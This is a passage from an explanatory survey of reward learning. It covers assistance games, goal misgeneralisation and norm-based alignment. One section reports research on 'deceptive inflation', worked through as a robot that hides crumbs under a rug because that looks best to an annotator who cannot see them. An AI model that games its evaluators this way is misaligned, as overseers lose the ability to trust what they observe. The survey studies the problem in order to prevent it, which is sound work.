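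Absolute judgements can remove some of the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model for language models that gives each answer an average score and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, because the predictions stay the same if all the averages shift by the same amount, or if all the averages and standard deviations are multiplied by the same factor. Adding judgements against two fixed thresholds settles both numbers. Suppose an answer's score is normally distributed, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 16% chance of exceeding 1. The average must then be about one standard deviation above 0 and one below 1, so both the average and the standard deviation are about 0.5. The green band gives reward sketches one such threshold, and a second, perhaps for "worse than not starting", could help in the same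 way.

### Mistakes that look like values

These results assume that researchers know how people's answers depend on what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is what the person values and the planner $p$ is how they turn values into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees $\pi$ but not $p$ or $R$.

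Some operators in the 2019 recordings failed to finish the task they were demonstrating. The natural explanation is that they wanted to finish and were clumsy, but the recordings would fit equally well if they wanted to fail and were bad at it. In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain the behaviour, then so do a planner that minimises reward and the reward function $-R$. Watching the operator in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, because both always predict the same actions.

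Choosing the simpler explanation, as scientists normally would, doesn't work here because a program for the reversed pair is hardly longer than one for the original. Plainly absurd explanations can be simpler still, such as one in which a person acts the same way whatever they value. A realistic account has to include many details about human bias, so it is probably more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. An algorithm needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. In sketching, the instructions supply one such assumption, that a higher curve means the annotator sees more progress. This is reasonable for stacking blocks, but it connects the curve only to the annotator's opinion of the attempt, not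 to what would be good for the annotator overall.

More specific assumptions about people can also be wrong. The regret account of preferences disputes that people judge clips by summed reward, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who don't look closely. In its model, the log-odds of choosing clip $A$ over clip $B$ are

$$\ell = \beta\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the clips' true values, $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays to them, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the clip on the left. If people choose $A$ 73% of the time, $\ell$ is about 1. This could mean that $A$ is better by 1 and there is no default. It could also mean that $B$ is better by 1, and that a default of 2 outweighs the difference. More answers of the same kind or a larger network cannot separate these explanations. Changing how people see the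 clips might. Showing each pair again with the sides swapped, for example, would expose a habit of picking the left one.

### Approving what looks right

Even annotators who pay full attention can miss what happened if the camera didn't show it. The contractors who compared Atari clips for Ibarz and colleagues were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. That is sensible for a video game, but the most important outcome in a kitchen may be out of view.

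Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what a policy learns from such judgements in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that people form beliefs about what they can't see and judge the attempt by its expected return under those beliefs. The policy that maximises the learned reward is then the one that looks best to the annotator.

Suppose a robot has to clear crumbs off the floor. Crumbs in the dustpan are worth 1 and crumbs under the rug are worth 0. The time penalty is 0.1 for sweeping them under the rug, 0.3 for using the dustpan, and 0.4 for using the dustpan and also holding it up to the camera. The annotator sees the clean floor and the time taken, but not where the crumbs went, and infers nothing from the time.

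| Behaviour | True return | How it looks if the annotator is 80% sure of the dustpan | How it looks if the annotator is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the rug | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Into the dustpan | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Into the dustpan, then show it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The robot learns to use the rug if its annotator is trusting. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes people overestimate it. With a more suspicious annotator, the robot learns to waste time showing the pan, which they call overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that when each situation always produces the same view, a policy trained this way either is truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

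If researchers know what annotators believe about the hidden parts, they can include those beliefs in the reward model. This sometimes lets them recover the true return, apart from a constant. But if two very different returns would produce the same answers, researchers can't tell them apart from the answers alone. The annotators' beliefs may also be wrong in ways the researchers don't know about. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how an inaccurate model of the environment distorts beliefs about unseen states and, through them, the learned reward. For a real robot, adding a camera is probably easier than modelling the annotator's beliefs, if researchers know where to point it.

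### A correct reward and a different goal

A reward function can be right in every situation and still produce a policy that pursues something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. During training, the coin was always on the right. When the researchers moved it afterwards, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

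They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from causal confusion in a reward model because the reward here never favoured the end of the level. The two goals led to the same behaviour throughout training. In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

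In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may or may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour in 2% of training situations. A policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return may keep that policy.

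Their alternative is to train on the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the policy ignores the coin, these are the situations where ignoring it loses the most reward. They prove that this method prevents goal misgeneralisation if the training is good enough. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training needed the goals to call for different behaviour in about 10% of levels, and in the third about 1%. The new methods mostly worked with smaller shares. The most advanced one, which received the exact best score for each level, worked with every non-zero share they tested. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on a game with keys and chests.

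The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations too. For a robot that learns from sketches, somebody would have to create those situations and sketch them correctly.

Robot policies show similar habits, although the known examples come from imitation learning and don't involve a correct reward. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that a policy can succeed by learning where each object usually stands, which hides that it would grasp the wrong one if the objects were moved. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested policies with one object on the table and instructions that sometimes named a different one. The policies tended to grasp the object on the table even when the instruction named another.

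### Whose judgement counts

The 2019 ranking loss works well when annotators use different scales, but it has no good way to handle disagreement about what they want.

Suppose one housemate thinks the kitchen is tidier in frame $A$ and another prefers frame $B$, both by more than 0.2. Let $d$ be the network's score for $A$ minus its score for $B$. The total loss is

$$\max\{0,\, 0.1 - d\} + \max\{0,\, 0.1 + d\},$$

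which has its lowest value, 0.2, for any $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The network is free to choose within that range. If a third housemate sides with the first, the first term counts twice and the loss is lowest at $d = 0.1$. The majority gets the full margin it would have had if everyone agreed, and the learned reward contains no trace of the minority's view. The outcome therefore depends on who drew the most sketches.

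People might also exaggerate to get their way. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. They show that impossibility theorems about voting apply to this setting, so people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. In the game they analyse, people reveal their preferences by choosing options that affect their own payoff, so lying means giving up some of that payoff, whereas someone who draws a misleading curve gives up nothing. The ranking loss limits the effect of exaggeration, since a difference of 0.9 between two frames has no more effect than one of 0.3, but a person could still gain influence by drawing more curves.

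Other people affected by the robot never get to draw reward sketches, such as the neighbour downstairs who hears every dropped block and the cleaner who has to work around the robot. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They argue that reward modelling would work with any answer, given enough feedback, and limit their paper to one agent and one user. That is a fair way to narrow a technical problem, but whoever deploys the robot still has to answer the question, if only by choosing the annotators.

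### Keeping the reward uncertain

All the methods so far produce a reward function and then optimise it as if it were correct. An assistance game instead treats the reward as unknown to the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

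In the wooden table example, suppose dragging the block is worth 10 if the owner doesn't mind scratches and −40 if they do. Lifting it is slower and worth 6 either way. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 1 from the value, and then choose the better action. Let $p$ be the probability that the owner doesn't mind.

| Action | Expected value | At $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | $10p - 40(1-p)$ | 5 |
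| Lift | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then act | $10p + 6(1-p) - 1$ | 8.6 |

A robot that treated the most likely reward function as certain would drag the block, but one that kept track of its uncertainty would first ask the owner whether dragging is acceptable. If it couldn't ask, it would lift the block, even though the owner probably doesn't mind dragging.

The robot can also learn by watching. Suppose the owner puts a hot pan straight on the table, which has a 50% chance if they don't mind damage and a 2% chance if they do. The probability $p$ that they don't mind damage rises to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.002) \approx 0.996$. Dragging is best when $p$ is above about 0.98, so the robot drags without asking. If the owner had instead slipped a coaster under a cup, with respective chances of 10% and 60%, $p$ would fall to 0.6 and the robot would ask.

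Because the person knows the robot is learning, they can also act to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the person's best action depends on what the robot currently believes, and that the robot has to interpret each action in light of the person's whole strategy. Reward sketches would be one more kind of evidence in this scheme. The robot would keep many reward functions that fit the curves, including some that penalize scratches heavily, and ask the person about cases where those functions disagree.

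The practical difficulty has been the number of possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments had about ten or fewer possible reward functions, in small two-dimensional worlds. Its environment, where an assistant helps a person build in Minecraft, has about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The algorithms guarantee that the pair's total reward approaches at least a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have achieved.

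Uncertainty helps only if the true reward function is among the possibilities the robot considers. If the programmers never considered that scratches might matter, the robot can't learn that they do from seeing a coaster. The robot also needs a model of how people act on their values, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that a person may not have a utility function at all, which is a different problem from not knowing which one they have. If some values can't be weighed on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the robot is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist. Even so, the paper grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches and lead a system to accept correction. Most owners can probably say what would compensate them for a scratched table, so the objection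 has more force for a robot that helps care for a relative than for one that stacks blocks.

### Principles and standards

Another option is to write down what the agent should do. Constitutional AI has a language model criticise its own answers against written principles, revise them and then train on the revisions. A rule such as "do not damage furniture without permission" covers tables that don't appear in any sketched episode, and people affected by the robot, such as a downstairs neighbour, can read the rule and object to it.

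A person or a model still has to apply the rule, deciding, for example, whether a faint mark is damage or whether permission to drag one block covers the next. The reward models that overlooked the collision between the lid and the bowl had the relevant rule in their instructions but applied it badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a language model can learn to reason reliably about such questions just by imitating people or criticising itself. They would combine such a model with formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments. They also point out that, without some theory of good reasoning, the only test of a model's reasoning is whether its conclusions agree with fallible human judgement. That remains true, although language models have improved a great deal since then.

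Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main argument is against the assumption, which much of the field makes, that people's values can be represented as preferences and that an aligned system should satisfy those preferences as far as possible. They argue that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment somebody asks. Preferences change as people learn or get used to bad conditions, and people cannot rank some options at all. An agent that satisfies someone's current preferences may also change them in ways the person would not have wanted.

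They don't reject reward learning altogether. In a narrow setting such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a single number can represent the result. They include judgements of how well a robot achieves its goal among these narrow cases. Such a judgement rates the behaviour as an example of its kind, such as a good attempt at stacking, rather than as good overall. A reward model that learns from these judgements can guide the robot within the task, but there is little reason to expect it to generalise further. The evidence from sketching fits this view well.

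For systems with a wider scope, they propose standards suited to the system's role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. A household robot would then have to meet the standard of a good household assistant rather than simply do whatever its owner currently prefers. Neighbours would have a say in that standard, so it could limit noise at midnight even if the owner didn't mind it.

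A defender of reward modelling could reply that people would still have to judge whether the robot met the standard, and a network would still have to learn from those judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this, but they would ask people to judge whether an action meets an agreed norm, rather than which outcome they prefer all things considered. An annotator can answer "did the robot damage the table?" without deciding how much a stack of blocks is worth.

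The harder problem for their proposal is reaching agreement. They favour methods based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences, though they describe their paper as a broad review and a research programme, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. A landlord and a tenant may still disagree about how much wear on a table is acceptable, and someone then has to decide which standard the robot follows.
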